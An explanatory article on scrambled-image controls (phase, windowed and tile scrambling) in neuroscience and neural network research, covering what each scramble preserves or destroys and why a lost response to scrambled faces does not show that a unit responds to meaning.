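# Scrambled-image controls for testing whether neural network units respond to semantic categories

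## Why a response to faces need not be a response to the category "face"

A scrambled-image control tests what a part of a visual system responds to. Researchers measure its response to photographs of one category, often faces, and then to unrecognisable altered images that keep some of the photographs' visual properties. If the response drops for the altered images, the properties they kept cannot have been enough to produce the original response. Neuroscientists developed the test in studies of monkeys and people, and other researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks. They often use it to support the stronger conclusion that part of a network responds to the meaning of an image, in this case the fact that it shows a face, but the test alone can't establish that.

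### Units, receptive fields and selectivity

A vision network is a stack of layers. The bottom layer takes in the pixels of an image, and each layer above takes in the numbers computed by the one below. A *unit* is one element of a layer, and its response to an image is a single number. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so a unit in that layer is one filter (or "channel") at one position. The closest equivalent in a brain is a neuron, whose response is its firing rate. Functional MRI (fMRI) gives one number for the many neurons in each voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres across, so it cannot resolve single neurons.

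A unit's *receptive field* is the region of the image that can affect its response. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, receptive fields usually span only half a degree to one degree of the visual field (Tovee and Rolls, 1994). Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, several stages later, have very large receptive fields that nearly always include the centre of gaze. Receptive fields also grow from layer to layer in neural networks, because each unit pools a patch of the layer below. In VisNet, a four-layer model of the visual pathway described in *Invariant visual object recognition* (Robinson and Rolls, 2015), the top units receive information from the whole input image.

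*Category selectivity* means a reliably stronger response to images of one category than to images of others, and it comes in degrees. In *Visual neurones responsive to faces in the monkey temporal cortex*, Perrett, Rolls and Caan found at least 48 face-selective neurons among 497. Those neurons responded two to ten times as strongly to faces as to gratings, simple shapes or solid objects. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes earlier work on network units that met a much stricter standard. These units were "100% selective", meaning that they responded more strongly to every member of the category than to any non-member. When researchers write that a unit "prefers" faces, they mean only that it responds more strongly to faces.

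A claim that a cell is face-selective holds only for the images tested. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, concede that because the set of non-faces is infinite, a face-selective cell might respond more to something untested, such as armadillos. In response, they cite an experiment that recorded monkey neurons' responses to more than 1,000 natural images. For some cells, the 70 most effective images all contained faces, and the next best drew less than a fifth of the maximal response. This selectivity is about as strong as it gets, but the result still leaves open which property of those 70 images the cells were responding to.

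### What photographs of faces have in common

Photographs of faces show round outlines and smoothly shaded skin, while photographs of houses show straight edges, corners and repeated detail. Face photographs also have a typical *spatial frequency* content (the mix of coarse and fine variation in brightness across the picture), because photographers frame faces in much the same way. A unit that measured only roundness, or only smooth shading, would give larger numbers for the faces than for the houses, so it would count as face-selective by the definition above.

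Brain regions that prefer one category can also prefer certain shapes. The fusiform face area (FFA), on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds more to faces than to other objects. The parahippocampal place area (PPA) responds to scenes, even to empty rooms, but only weakly to single objects and not at all to faces. According to *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, the FFA also responded more to curvy textures such as bubbles than to rectilinear ones such as metal gratings, and more to round chairs than to angular chairs. The PPA showed the opposite preference. Neither region showed a significant effect for plain arrays of circles and diamonds, so the preferences seem to depend on fairly natural images.

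Smooth shading can increase the FFA's response even when category is held constant. In one experiment in *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, 15 people viewed smooth and freckled faces, and the FFA responded more to the smooth ones. Early visual areas responded more to the freckled faces, so the FFA's bias did not simply come from them. Visual features may also confound behavioural comparisons of faces with objects. *Faces under continuous flash suppression capture attention faster than objects* showed a picture to one eye and hid it by flashing patterns to the other. People became aware of faces sooner than objects, but they also became aware of round objects sooner than angular ones, and the paper attributes the advantage of faces to their curves.

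Roundness and smoothness most likely contribute to the FFA's response to faces but do not fully explain it. *Distinct response properties between the FFA to faces and the PPA* reported that changes in contrast did not affect the FFA's response to faces but altered the PPA's response. Kanwisher and Yovel point to Mooney faces, stylised two-tone pictures that people readily see as faces when upright but hardly at all when upside down. The FFA responded almost twice as strongly to the upright ones. Turning a picture upside down changes neither its spatial frequencies nor its amount of curvature, so neither property can fully explain the response.

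*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* found that face cells in monkeys responded more strongly to objects that look like faces, such as a handbag whose clasps suggest eyes, than to matched ordinary objects. The difference shrank but remained when the experimenters cut the pictures into quadrants and rearranged them. The paper's title attributes the response to object parts, while *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) cites an experiment of this kind as a sign that low-level features drive the cells. These are different explanations, although "it's just visual features" could describe either.

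### The ladder of explanations

The rivals form a rough ladder, from properties that a light meter could pick up to properties that require knowing what the thing is.

| Explanation | What the unit would be tracking | Why faces would score high |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | Overall light level and the spread between light and dark | Portraits share their lighting and background |
| Amplitude spectrum | How much of each spatial frequency and orientation the image contains, regardless of where | Faces have fewer long straight edges than buildings |
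| Local features | A particular edge, curve or colour patch somewhere in the receptive field | A dark spot on lighter skin, as at an eye |
| Texture statistics | Which local features tend to occur together across a region | Skin and hair look alike from one picture to the next |
| Shape and parts | Outlines, recognisable parts and their arrangement | An oval with two eyes above a mouth |
| Meaning | Membership of the category, however the member looks | It is a face |

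*Low-level features* are brightness, contrast, spatial frequency and edge orientation. *Mid-level features* are textures, curvature, contours and object parts, which are more complex than edges but not enough to define a category.

Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984) showed in *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque* that it takes patient work to determine whether a cell responds to a simple feature or to something more abstract. Four of their neurons ignored bars but responded to random dots and to patches of artificial fur. Texture described these responses better than high spatial frequency did, because although blurring the picture abolished them, none of the four neurons responded to striped gratings at any frequency from 0.25 to 16 cycles per degree. Another neuron appeared to detect hands. A white cut-out of a hand drove it nearly as well as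 a realistic model did, and a much smaller cut-out of a monkey's hand also worked. Filling in the gaps between the fingers eliminated the response. Desimone and his colleagues concluded only that the neuron was sensitive to the shape of a hand.

The strongest claim, that a unit is semantic, is the hardest to pin down because "semantic" can mean several things. *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties* (Coggan, Baker and Andrews, 2016) contrasts a visual representation, based on image statistics, with a semantic one, which reflects the object's meaning. In a modest sense, a unit is semantic if its response follows category membership through every change of appearance. The FFA partly meets this standard, since it responds to frontal photographs, profiles, line drawings and cat faces, but a good enough shape detector could also respond to all of these.

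In a more demanding sense, a semantic response requires a link to knowledge, so a unit that carried the concept of a particular person should respond to that person's voice or name as well as their face. Evidence from brains suggests that the face regions don't meet this requirement. People with prosopagnosia, who have lost the ability to recognise faces, can still identify the same individuals by voice or from a description. Puce, Allison and colleagues (1996), in *Differential sensitivity of human visual cortex to faces, letterstrings, and textures*, concluded that the face regions handle perceptual features and that semantic processing happens further downstream. Even Kanwisher and Yovel, who argue strongly that the FFA is specialised for faces, reject the idea that it processes semantic information about people.

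A unit might also count as semantic because of how the rest of the system uses its output. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes an experiment that artificially activated face-selective units in a network that handles both images and language. When 15% of those units were activated, the model's output reported a face for nearly every image. This is good evidence about the units' downstream role, but it does not settle which features of a photograph activate them.

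### The logic of the control

Write r(x) for a unit's response to an image x, and F(x) for the values of some set of features in that image, for instance its amplitude spectrum. Let S be a scramble that keeps those features, so that F(S(x)) = F(x). The hypothesis under test is that the response depends on F alone, which means that some function g exists with r(x) = g(F(x)) for every image. Then

r(S(x)) = g(F(S(x))) = g(F(x)) = r(x).

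If a unit's response depends only on features that scrambling preserves, the unit must respond equally to an image and its scramble. If the two responses differ, those features are not the sole cause of the response.

If a unit responds differently to intact and scrambled faces, it depends on something that scrambling changed. That could be any changed property, of which meaning is only one, and the features that scrambling preserved may still account for most of the response. For example, a hypothetical unit that measures roundness on a scale from 0 to 1 might average 0.8 for faces and 0.2 for houses. If scrambling keeps the faces' amplitude spectrum but destroys every outline, their average might fall to 0.1. The unit would pass the control because its response to intact faces is eight times its response to scrambled ones, even though it measures only roundness.

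A unit responds only to its own region of the image, its receptive field, so the scramble has to preserve F within that region as well as over the whole picture. For example, a unit that responds only to brightness may have a small receptive field at the centre of the image. That field covers a cheek in the original but may cover dark hair after the picture is shuffled, so the unit's response changes even though the image's total brightness does not. Scrambling can also add features, such as sharp edges where pieces meet, and an added feature may suppress the unit's response. Rolls, Baylis and Leonard (1985), in *Role of low and high spatial frequencies*, found that information in certain frequency bands inhibited face-selective neurons.

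When a response survives scrambling, whatever the scramble destroyed was not necessary for it. This can be direct evidence against a response to meaning, so it is more useful for that question than a lost response, which is never direct evidence in favour. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, scrambled faces activated the same places in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex as intact faces did, and the paper takes this to suggest an organisation by shape rather than semantic category.

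### From monkey neurons to networks

The method grew out of a 1969 report by Charles Gross and colleagues of a neuron in the inferior temporal cortex that seemed selective for the shape of a monkey's hand. Three years later they reported a few cells that responded best to photographs of faces. People speculated about cells for specific objects, but nobody surveyed them systematically until Desimone and colleagues did in 1984. They tested 151 neurons in anaesthetised macaques with bars, edges and fourteen solid objects, including a plastic head, a banana, a spider and several brushes. When a neuron responded selectively to an object, they tried variations on it, including photographs cut into four to ten pieces and rearranged. Only five neurons appeared selective for a specific object, two for hands and three for faces.

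They then moved to a small zone deep in the superior temporal sulcus, a long fold in the temporal lobe, where 17 of 50 neurons were face-selective. For all 20 face cells, removing any component of the face weakened the response, and rearranging the internal parts virtually eliminated it. In one typical cell, removing the eyes, the snout or the colour each reduced the response by about 40%. The rearranged pieces were large enough to leave an eye or a patch of fur more or less whole, so the result is evidence against local features and texture as the explanation. The arrangement of the parts could still explain the response, and this is the explanation the paper gives.

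Studies of people followed in the 1990s. In *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, Allison, Ginter and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the visual cortex of 24 patients viewing faces, cars, butterflies, and scrambled faces and cars. One electrical wave appeared only for intact faces. The scrambled faces had the same luminance as the intact ones, so luminance could not explain the difference. An early fMRI study, *Face-sensitive regions in human extrastriate cortex studied by functional MRI*, repeatedly alternated ten unfamiliar faces with ten scrambled faces of equal luminance.

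Such contrasts led to the *functional localizer*, a standard image set and statistical comparison that finds a selective region in each individual. The FFA's exact position varies from person to person, so researchers first locate it with a short scan, typically comparing faces with objects, and then measure its response to new images. Many localizers include scrambled pictures. *Conceptual Knowledge Shapes the Neural Representations of Learned Faces in Non-Visual Regions* used a localizer with faces, scenes and scrambled faces that kept the amplitude spectrum of the originals.

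Researchers have also used scrambled-image controls on neural networks. Robinson and Rolls tested whether units in VisNet and a rival model needed an object's parts to be in the right places, as many inferior temporal neurons do. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, ran a full localizer with scrambled images on modern networks. They took this design to ensure that the selectivity was semantic, which is a stronger conclusion than the control supports. Which explanations such a result rules out depends on what the scrambling preserved, and the word "scrambled" barely specifies that. *Face detection mechanisms* lists studies in which it meant a face-like pattern with its vertical symmetry altered, an image altered with a model of texture, or a face put through a smooth distortion.

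## Phase scrambling: keeping the frequencies and randomising their positions

Phase scrambling produces an image with the same amplitude spectrum as the original. Every image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own spacing and tilt. A wave's *amplitude* is the strength of its stripes, and its *phase* is their position. Phase scrambling keeps each wave's amplitude but shifts its phase by a random amount. The result looks something like a patch of cloud. It has as much coarse and fine variation as the photograph, in the same directions, but no eyes, outline or background.

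### The procedure

For a greyscale image x with M rows and N columns, the steps are:

1. Take the discrete Fourier transform. This gives one complex number for every frequency (u, v), where u counts cycles down the image and v counts cycles across it: X(u,v) = Σ x(m,n) e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N)), summed over all pixels (m, n).
2. Write each number as an amplitude and a phase: X(u,v) = A(u,v) e^(iφ(u,v)).
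3. Draw a random phase θ(u,v) for every frequency, uniformly between −π and π, subject to the condition θ(−u,−v) = −θ(u,v).
4. Add the random phases to the original ones and leave the amplitudes alone: X′(u,v) = A(u,v) e^(i(φ(u,v) + θ(u,v))).
5. Take the inverse transform: x′(m,n) = (1/MN) Σ X′(u,v) e^(2πi(um/M + vn/N)), summed over all frequencies.
6. If some pixels are now darker than black or brighter than white, bring them back into range.

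The first five steps follow *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization* (2011), in which Galerne, Gousseau and Morel sought a fast way to generate artificial textures. Experimenters need the sixth step if they show the result on a screen.

Step 3 includes the condition because brightness is a real number, while the transform works with complex ones. The imaginary parts cancel only if the frequencies (u, v) and (−u, −v) have equal amplitudes and opposite phases. A few frequencies, including frequency zero, which carries the mean brightness, are their own mirror images, so giving them random phases would break this rule. *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons* applies the rule in one dimension, to the brightness of a single video pixel over 30 frames. The experimenters kept the original phases of the mean and the highest frequency,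 drew 14 random phases for the frequencies in between, and filled the remaining 14 places with the negatives of those phases in reverse order.

A shortcut is to replace the picture's phases with those of a white-noise image, which already have the right symmetry because the noise image consists of real numbers. Perry and Singh (2014) did this to faces in *Localizing evoked and induced responses to faces using magnetoencephalography*. For a greyscale picture, adding random phases is equivalent to substituting them, since a uniformly random shift of any angle is itself uniformly random. *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* uses another common recipe, which is to randomise the phases and take the real part of the inverse transform. This is harmless if the phases have the symmetry, because the imaginary part is then only rounding error. If they lack it,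 taking the real part multiplies each amplitude by a random factor between 0 and 1, so the scramble no longer preserves the picture's amplitudes.

A colour image has red, green and blue channels, each with its own transform. Galerne and colleagues add the *same* random phases to all three, so the channels move together. With separate random phases, the red part of a patch of skin would move separately from the green part, and the scramble would contain colours that were not in the photograph.

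### A bright-spot detector that passes the control

A single row of eight brightness values is enough to show what this procedure can and cannot rule out. Let the original be one bright spot on a black background:

8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

Its transform has eight coefficients, numbered 0 to 7, and each equals 8. All the waves are equally strong and have phase zero, so they peak together at the first position and cancel everywhere else.

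Now slide one wave along by half a cycle. The wave that completes two cycles across the row contributes 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0 to the total, and it occupies coefficients 2 and 6, which are mirror images. Flipping the sign of both coefficients turns the wave upside down and leaves all eight amplitudes at 8. The inverse transform gives

4, 0, 4, 0, −4, 0, 4, 0

Both rows add up to 8, and both have an energy (the sum of the squared values) of 64. Their amplitude spectra are also identical, but the scrambled row no longer contains the single spot.

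Suppose a unit takes the brightest value in the row, subtracts 5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs 3 for the original and 0 for the scramble, so it clearly passes the control, even though it detects only a bright spot. Any other scramble would also weaken its response. The original reaches 8 because all its waves peak in the same place, and no choice of phases can produce a higher value from these amplitudes. The only phases that reach 8 again are those that shift the spot along the row without changing it.

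### What the scramble keeps and what it destroys

Scrambling a full image keeps and loses the same properties as in the example. The mean stays the same because the phase at frequency zero does not change. The total energy stays the same because it depends only on the amplitudes: Σ x² = (1/MN) Σ A². Since the mean and the energy are fixed, so is the standard deviation of the pixel values, which vision scientists call RMS contrast. *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* reports that its scrambled images matched the originals in mean brightness and RMS contrast to within the computer's rounding error.

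Phase scrambling also preserves the *autocorrelation*, which measures how well one pixel's brightness predicts that of another a given distance away, averaged over the whole picture. The squared amplitudes determine the autocorrelation completely, so every average relationship between two pixels stays the same. Relationships among three or more pixels can change, and these include most of what people would call structure.

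Holding these properties constant is still useful, as Perry and Singh's experiment shows. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, while 20 people viewed 30 faces and their phase scrambles. When they compared the fast "gamma" rhythm during faces with the same rhythm before any picture appeared, it increased across much of the occipital cortex, most strongly near the early visual areas. When they compared faces with scrambles, the difference was further forward, close to a known face region, and it extended to the area around the FFA after they narrowed the frequency band. They concluded that the first comparison had mostly picked up image contrast, which they might have mistaken for a response to faces without the scrambles.

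The guarantee holds between an image and its own scramble, and not between an image and somebody else's. Chang, Pyles and colleagues (2018), in *BOLD5000*, a large public set of fMRI recordings, used a localizer with scenes, objects and scrambled images, and made all the scrambles from the scenes. For scenes that is a matched control. But they also located an object-selective region by comparing objects with these same scrambles, and there the two sides can differ in amplitude spectrum as well as in structure. (They do note that they had not designed the localizer to find object areas.)

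Edges are the most important loss. A sharp edge needs waves of many frequencies to cross from dark to light at the same place, and random phases break that alignment. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* did the opposite, keeping the phases of small natural images and drawing the amplitudes at random. The edges largely remained, which confirms that they depend on phase.

Phase scrambling is an imperfect control for "low-level features", because edges are low-level features too. Gong, Xuan and colleagues (2018) raise this objection in *The extraction of natural scene gist in visual crowding*. They point out that phase scrambling alters edges and contours, so a changed response may come from those changes and not from lost meaning. The type of distortion made little difference in their own task, in which students classified scenes at the side of their vision while other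 pictures surrounded the target. The students were right 78% of the time when the surrounding pictures were phase scrambled and 80% when they were smoothly distorted, which was not a significant difference. But these were separate groups of 22 and 17 people, and testing how much neighbouring pictures interfere is quite different from testing what one unit responds to. The objection still holds in principle, and it matters most for units in the early layers of a network, where edges drive much of the response.

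Galerne and colleagues found that their method also failed to reproduce cracks in bark, knots in wood, visible leaves, brick walls, and surfaces whose dominant direction changes from one area to another. It reproduced pebbles, wet sand, waves, and roof tiles seen from far away so well that observers usually consider the copy equivalent to the original. They call these surfaces micro-textures. The severity of the control therefore depends on the category, because phase scrambling removes nearly everything that makes a photograph of a face look like a face but almost nothing from a close-up of sand.

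### Scrambling by degrees

Scrambling can be partial. An experimenter can mix the original phases with random ones in varying proportions to produce a series of images, usually labelled by *phase coherence*, from pure noise (0%) to the untouched photograph (100%).

The mixing is less simple than it sounds, because phases are angles. The angles 170° and −170° are only 20° apart, but their ordinary average is 0°, which points the opposite way. Rousselet, Husk and colleagues (2009), in *Age-related delay in information accrual for faces*, warn that plain averaging produces too many phases near 0°. They used the *weighted mean phase* instead, which averages directions:

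φ′ = the angle of [w e^(iφ) + (1 − w) e^(iθ)]

Here φ is the original phase, θ the random one, and w a weight between 0 and 1. *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence* uses the same technique. Other experimenters move each phase a fixed fraction of the angular distance towards the random one. In *Bottom-up and top-down computations in word- and face-selective cortex*, 25% coherence means that each phase moves 75% of that distance. Hohn, Tiemann and colleagues (2025) scaled random phase shifts in a similar way in *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception*. Their feedback signal was a face that became clearer as participants shifted a brain rhythm in the desired direction.

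The same percentage can move a wave by different amounts under the circular rule and the formula above. If the random phase lies 120° from the original, 25% on the circular rule moves the wave by 90°, while a weight of 0.25 in the formula moves it by about 101°.

A series of images with graded phase coherence shows how much structure a response requires. In Rousselet and colleagues' experiment, 13 younger adults needed 33% coherence on average to tell two faces apart with 75% accuracy, and 18 older adults needed 42%. The experimenters also measured the N170, a negative peak in the brain's electrical activity roughly 170 milliseconds after a picture appears. It tends to be larger for faces than for other objects. At 0% coherence, where the image is pure noise, the younger group had no pronounced N170, but the older group did. A fully scrambled image can therefore evoke a signal that is normally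 larger for faces, so experimenters cannot assume it is a neutral baseline.

### Artefacts and their repairs

Phase scrambling also adds features that the photograph never showed, and experimenters have repairs for the main ones.

The Fourier transform treats an image as if it repeated endlessly, so the right side meets the left and the bottom meets the top. In a photograph with bright sky above and dark ground below, the top and bottom meet in a sharp horizontal edge. Such edges are invisible in the original because the phases confine them to the border. Scrambling keeps their energy but spreads it over the whole picture, producing what Galerne and colleagues describe as strong horizontal and vertical waves.

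To fix this, they scramble the photograph's "periodic component", a slightly different image. They find it by comparing each pixel with its neighbours, leaving out comparisons across the border, and solving for the image with the same mean that has exactly those differences even when its opposite sides touch. Fading the photograph to a uniform grey towards its borders also works, and faces on a plain background hardly have the problem. With either repair, the scramble shares its spectrum with the repaired image rather than the photograph, so a strict comparison should show the repaired image as the intact one. Hohn and colleagues instead left the lowest frequencies unscrambled, which removed the stripes but also left the broadest patches of light and dark where they were in the face.

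**Values out of range.** The scrambled row above contains a −4, and a screen cannot display negative brightness. Clipping that one value to zero changes the row to 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, which no longer matches the original in sum, energy or amplitudes. The sum rises from 8 to 12, the energy falls from 64 to 48, and the amplitudes change from all 8s to 12, 4, 4, 4, 12, 4, 4, 4.

Perry and Singh instead shifted and stretched the brightness scale of each scramble until it fitted the displayable range, then applied the same change to the original face, so the two images still had the same mean, contrast and spectrum. The original may not fit the range after this change. If the scale ran from the scrambled row's lowest value to its highest, the bright spot in the original would land at 1.5 times the maximum. Taking the limits from both images together avoids this. Another option is to lower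 the contrast in advance. *The visual gamma response to faces* set the standard deviation of its faces to 20% of the displayable range. If the mean is in the middle of that range, only about 1% of the pixels in a full scramble should fall outside it.

**Scrambling changes the spread of brightness values.** Each pixel of a scramble is the sum of many waves with independent random phases, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Photographs usually have a different distribution. A face on a grey background, for example, has many pixels of nearly the same brightness and a few extreme ones. *Kurtosis* measures how much of the variation comes from such rare extremes. It is 3 for a Gaussian, 6.1 for the bright-spot row and 2.2 for its scramble, although both rows have the same variance. Rousselet and colleagues found the same shift in their face images, where the histogram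 was Gaussian at 0% coherence and became steadily more skewed and kurtotic as coherence increased. Phase coherence accounted for most of the change in their participants' brain signals, but kurtosis also contributed separately.

This can be corrected by *histogram matching*, which gives one image the brightness distribution of another. In *Efficient coding of natural images*, the experimenters equalised the histograms of natural textures and their scrambles, then trained seven new mice on the equalised images, so that the mice could not use skewness or kurtosis to tell the two apart. However, histogram matching changes pixel values unevenly, which generally disturbs the amplitude spectrum, so it is hard to match both the histogram and the spectrum at once.

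In the eight-sample row, this choice changes the result. The row's histogram is one 8 and seven 0s, so any scramble with exactly that histogram has a single bright spot somewhere in the row. The bright-spot detector responds to it with 3, the same as for the original. The unit therefore correctly fails the histogram-matched control, although it passed the plain phase-scrambled one.

Phase scrambling spreads contrast over the whole frame. A portrait concentrates its detail in the face and leaves the background plain, but its phase scramble has detail everywhere. The total energy stays the same, but the response may not, because the responses of visual neurons level off as contrast rises. If each position in the eight-sample row contributed the square root of its distance from zero, the total would be about 2.8 for the original and 8 for the scramble.

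Experimenters can limit the spread by scrambling only a region around the object. *Bottom-up and top-down computations* scrambles only a two-degree square for faces and a narrow rectangle for words. Experimenters can also fill the background of the intact pictures with scrambled detail, so that both versions have detail throughout. But that makes the object harder to pick out, which may weaken the response. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, suspect that this happened in an earlier study that found no face-selective response in infants of three to four months.

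### Scrambling in small windows

Another way to keep detail in place is to scramble the image piece by piece. In their EEG study, Coggan and colleagues at the University of York compared *global scrambling*, which applies the procedure to the whole image, with *local scrambling*, which divides the image into a grid and scrambles each window separately. They used an 8 by 8 grid on images that were 400 pixels wide and filled eight degrees of the visual field, so each window measured 50 by 50 pixels and spanned one degree.

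Local scrambling comes closer than global scrambling to preserving the features within each receptive field. After a global scramble, a unit with a small field receives a sample of the image's average content, regardless of what that field contained before. In a local scramble, a window that covered hair keeps the brightness and frequency content of hair. One degree is about the upper end of the usual receptive-field size in the primary visual cortex, so the windows are roughly the right size for neurons there, although many of their fields will straddle two windows.

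A local scramble retains a good deal more of the original than a global one. The mean of every window survives, which amounts to an 8 by 8 thumbnail of the photograph, and so does the rough extent of the object. Coggan, Baker and Andrews, in an fMRI study of the FFA and PPA, describe local scrambles as preserving mid-level spatial properties that global scrambles destroy. To make sure that nobody in the EEG study recognised the objects through what remained, the experimenters showed all the global scrambles first, then the local ones, and the intact pictures last. (Even so, scrambles of both kinds evoked patterns of brain activity that differed by category.)

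Scrambling within windows creates its own problems. Each window has four borders, so the wrap-around problem now occurs 64 times per image, and new seams appear where neighbouring windows no longer fit together. Coggan, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)*, state that local scrambling preserves the overall amplitude spectrum, but this can only be approximately true, because waves longer than a window no longer line up from one window to the next. In that study, 21 people viewed bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes along with their local scrambles, and the first three visual areas all responded *more* to the scrambles than to the intact pictures. The seams may be part of the reason, and so may the spreading of contrast within each window. The two sets were therefore not equivalent for early visual areas, which provide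 the input to later stages.

### The control in use: faces and young infants

Rekow and colleagues' 2026 study shows what phase scrambling does best. The researchers tested whether infants under four months have brain responses selective for faces. Infants see poorly, so the team assembled a new set of photographs with larger, brighter subjects and smoother backgrounds than those used in earlier studies. A stronger response to the new set might mean only that the new faces differed more from the other pictures in brightness, colour or spatial frequency.

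The method makes selectivity easy to detect. Six pictures appear per second, and every sixth one is a face. Brain activity that is the same for every picture repeats six times per second. Activity that repeats once per second can arise only if something about the faces sets them apart from the other pictures.

The experimenters first tested 19 adults with intact and phase-scrambled versions of both sets. For the intact pictures, the once-per-second response averaged 2.21 microvolts with the new set and 1.81 with the old. For the scrambled pictures, it fell to 0.23 and 0.22 microvolts. Neither differed significantly from background noise, and a Bayesian analysis gave moderate evidence that they did not differ from each other. Afterwards, the adults looked for the one scrambled face in each series of six scrambled pictures and missed it more than 99% of the time. However, in *The Development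 of Global-Level Categorization*, which used the same kind of recording, phase-scrambled pictures still produced a small but significant category response of 0.12 microvolts, compared with 0.42 for the originals.

For adults, then, differences in amplitude spectrum, average brightness and average colour cannot explain the advantage of the new photographs. Rekow and colleagues' conclusion that the two sets do not differ in their low-level contributions is too broad, because phase scrambling destroys some low-level cues. For example, they fault another team's simplified pictures because every face in them was a pink oval, a cue that an infant could pick up without perceiving a face. Phase scrambling would keep the pink and destroy the oval, so a flat response to the scrambled pictures could not have revealed that flaw. Scrambling also destroys the larger size and cleaner outlines of the faces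 in the new set, so a flat response cannot rule out those cues either.

The infants saw only intact pictures. The 46 of them, aged 57 to 200 days, had a mean face-selective response of 0.73 microvolts to the new set and 0.25 to the old, and the younger half responded significantly only to the new set. Rekow and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the infants scrambled pictures, and they cite a 2015 experiment in which scrambling abolished the face response of infants aged four to six months. That is reasonable support for the older half of their sample. But the new claim is about infants averaging 100 days of age, whose eyes resolve mainly the coarser spatial frequencies, and nobody has yet ruled out that the amplitude spectrum alone explains their response.

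## Shuffling tiles and warping: keeping local pieces and breaking the whole

Phase scrambling preserves the strength of each spatial frequency in an image but destroys its edges. *Tile scrambling*, which many papers call box or grid scrambling, cuts the image into squares and shuffles them. This preserves edges within each square but breaks up anything larger. *Diffeomorphic warping* keeps the object in one piece but distorts it until people can no longer name it. Both tile scrambling and warping also add features that weren't in the original image.

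### Cutting and shuffling

Tile scrambling has three steps:

1. Divide the image into an n × n grid of equal squares.
2. Draw a random order for the squares.
3. Copy each square, without turning it, to its new place in the grid.

Shuffling tiles moves pixels without changing their values, so the mean, contrast and histogram stay exactly the same, and no value falls outside the displayable range. The bright-spot detector from the previous section therefore fails this control, as it did the histogram-matched one.

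The amplitude spectrum does change. The total energy stays the same, because it depends only on the pixel values, but some of it moves to other frequencies. Take a smooth ramp of eight values:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8

Cut into pairs and shuffled, it might become

5, 6, 1, 2, 7, 8, 3, 4

Neighbouring values in the original differ by 1, but each join in the scramble has a jump of 5. A unit that measured the largest jump would output 1 for the original and 5 for the scramble. A unit that computed 10 minus the largest jump would output 9 and 5, so it would pass the control just because it responds more strongly to smooth inputs.

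In a picture, these joins form straight horizontal and vertical seams. For an n × n grid, their total length is 2(n − 1) times the width of the picture, or 2 widths for four pieces and 30 for 256. Smaller tiles therefore remove more of the object but also add more edges, and either change could explain a response that falls steadily as the tiles shrink. Drawing thin grid lines over the intact pictures too would give both versions straight edges, but the match would be rough, because the contrast of real seams varies from place to place.

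Tile size sets the largest feature that the control holds constant. A single tile leaves the픽picture unchanged, and one-pixel tiles preserve only its histogram. Large pieces, like those Desimone and colleagues used, mainly test the arrangement of the parts. Other experimenters have rearranged the parts of silhouettes for a similar purpose. A grid of 1,024 pieces leaves only scraps of edge and shading, so a unit that stops responding to it may have needed either the arrangement of the parts or just one part, such as an eye.

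### How many positions see an undisturbed patch

Whether a unit sees the surviving pieces depends on the size of its receptive field. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide, a common input size for vision networks, and an 8 × 8 grid divides it into tiles of 28 pixels. Take a filter with a receptive field 11 pixels wide and move it one pixel at a time. Its left edge can fall at 28 different offsets within a tile. The field fits inside the tile at 28 − 11 + 1 = 18 of them and crosses a vertical seam at the other 10. The same count applies from top to bottom, so the share of positions that see an undisturbed patch is

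(18/28)² ≈ 0.41

The other 59% see at least one artificial border. For tiles of width T and a field of width R no larger than T, the share is ((T − R + 1)/T)². (The first-layer filters of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, are 11 pixels wide but move four pixels at a time. They visit only seven offsets in each direction, of which four or five fit, so the share is 33% or 51% depending on where the filter starts.)

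| Width of receptive field | 16 tiles of 56 pixels | 64 tiles of 28 pixels | 256 tiles of 14 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 93% | 86% | 73% |
| 11 pixels | 67% | 41% | 8% |
| 28 pixels | 27% | 0.1% | 0% |

A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so in an early layer the undisturbed patches produce the same responses as before, at new positions. The response of a whole channel, averaged over positions, therefore changes mainly because of the seams. But a single unit stays at one position, and its original tile has only a 1 in 64 chance of landing there again. Even if the unit detects only a patch of shading, its response can easily drop after shuffling, which lets it pass the control. Experimenters who test early units one at a time should also check the channel's average response.

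In a late layer, a unit's receptive field may cover the whole picture, so the unit receives all 64 tiles and all the seams. This is closer to the intended control, in which the same local content appears in a new arrangement. If the response falls, either the unit depends on something larger than a tile, such as an outline or a pair of eyes, or the seams are suppressing it. If the response stays the same, the unit is probably adding up local features wherever they occur. This is plausible in trained networks, since Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) list several studies in which networks trained to recognise objects relied heavily on surface texture. Which tiles and seams fall within a receptive field does not depend on the weights, so the same geometry applies to networks with random weights, which researchers have also tested with scrambled faces.

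### What tile scrambling does to a smooth object

Neuroscientists use tile scrambling to find the *lateral occipital cortex*, a region on the side of the brain that responds more to objects than to their scrambled versions. They usually call this region object-selective. *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, the study that compared smooth with freckled faces, examined how much of this difference in response comes from the features that scrambling changes.

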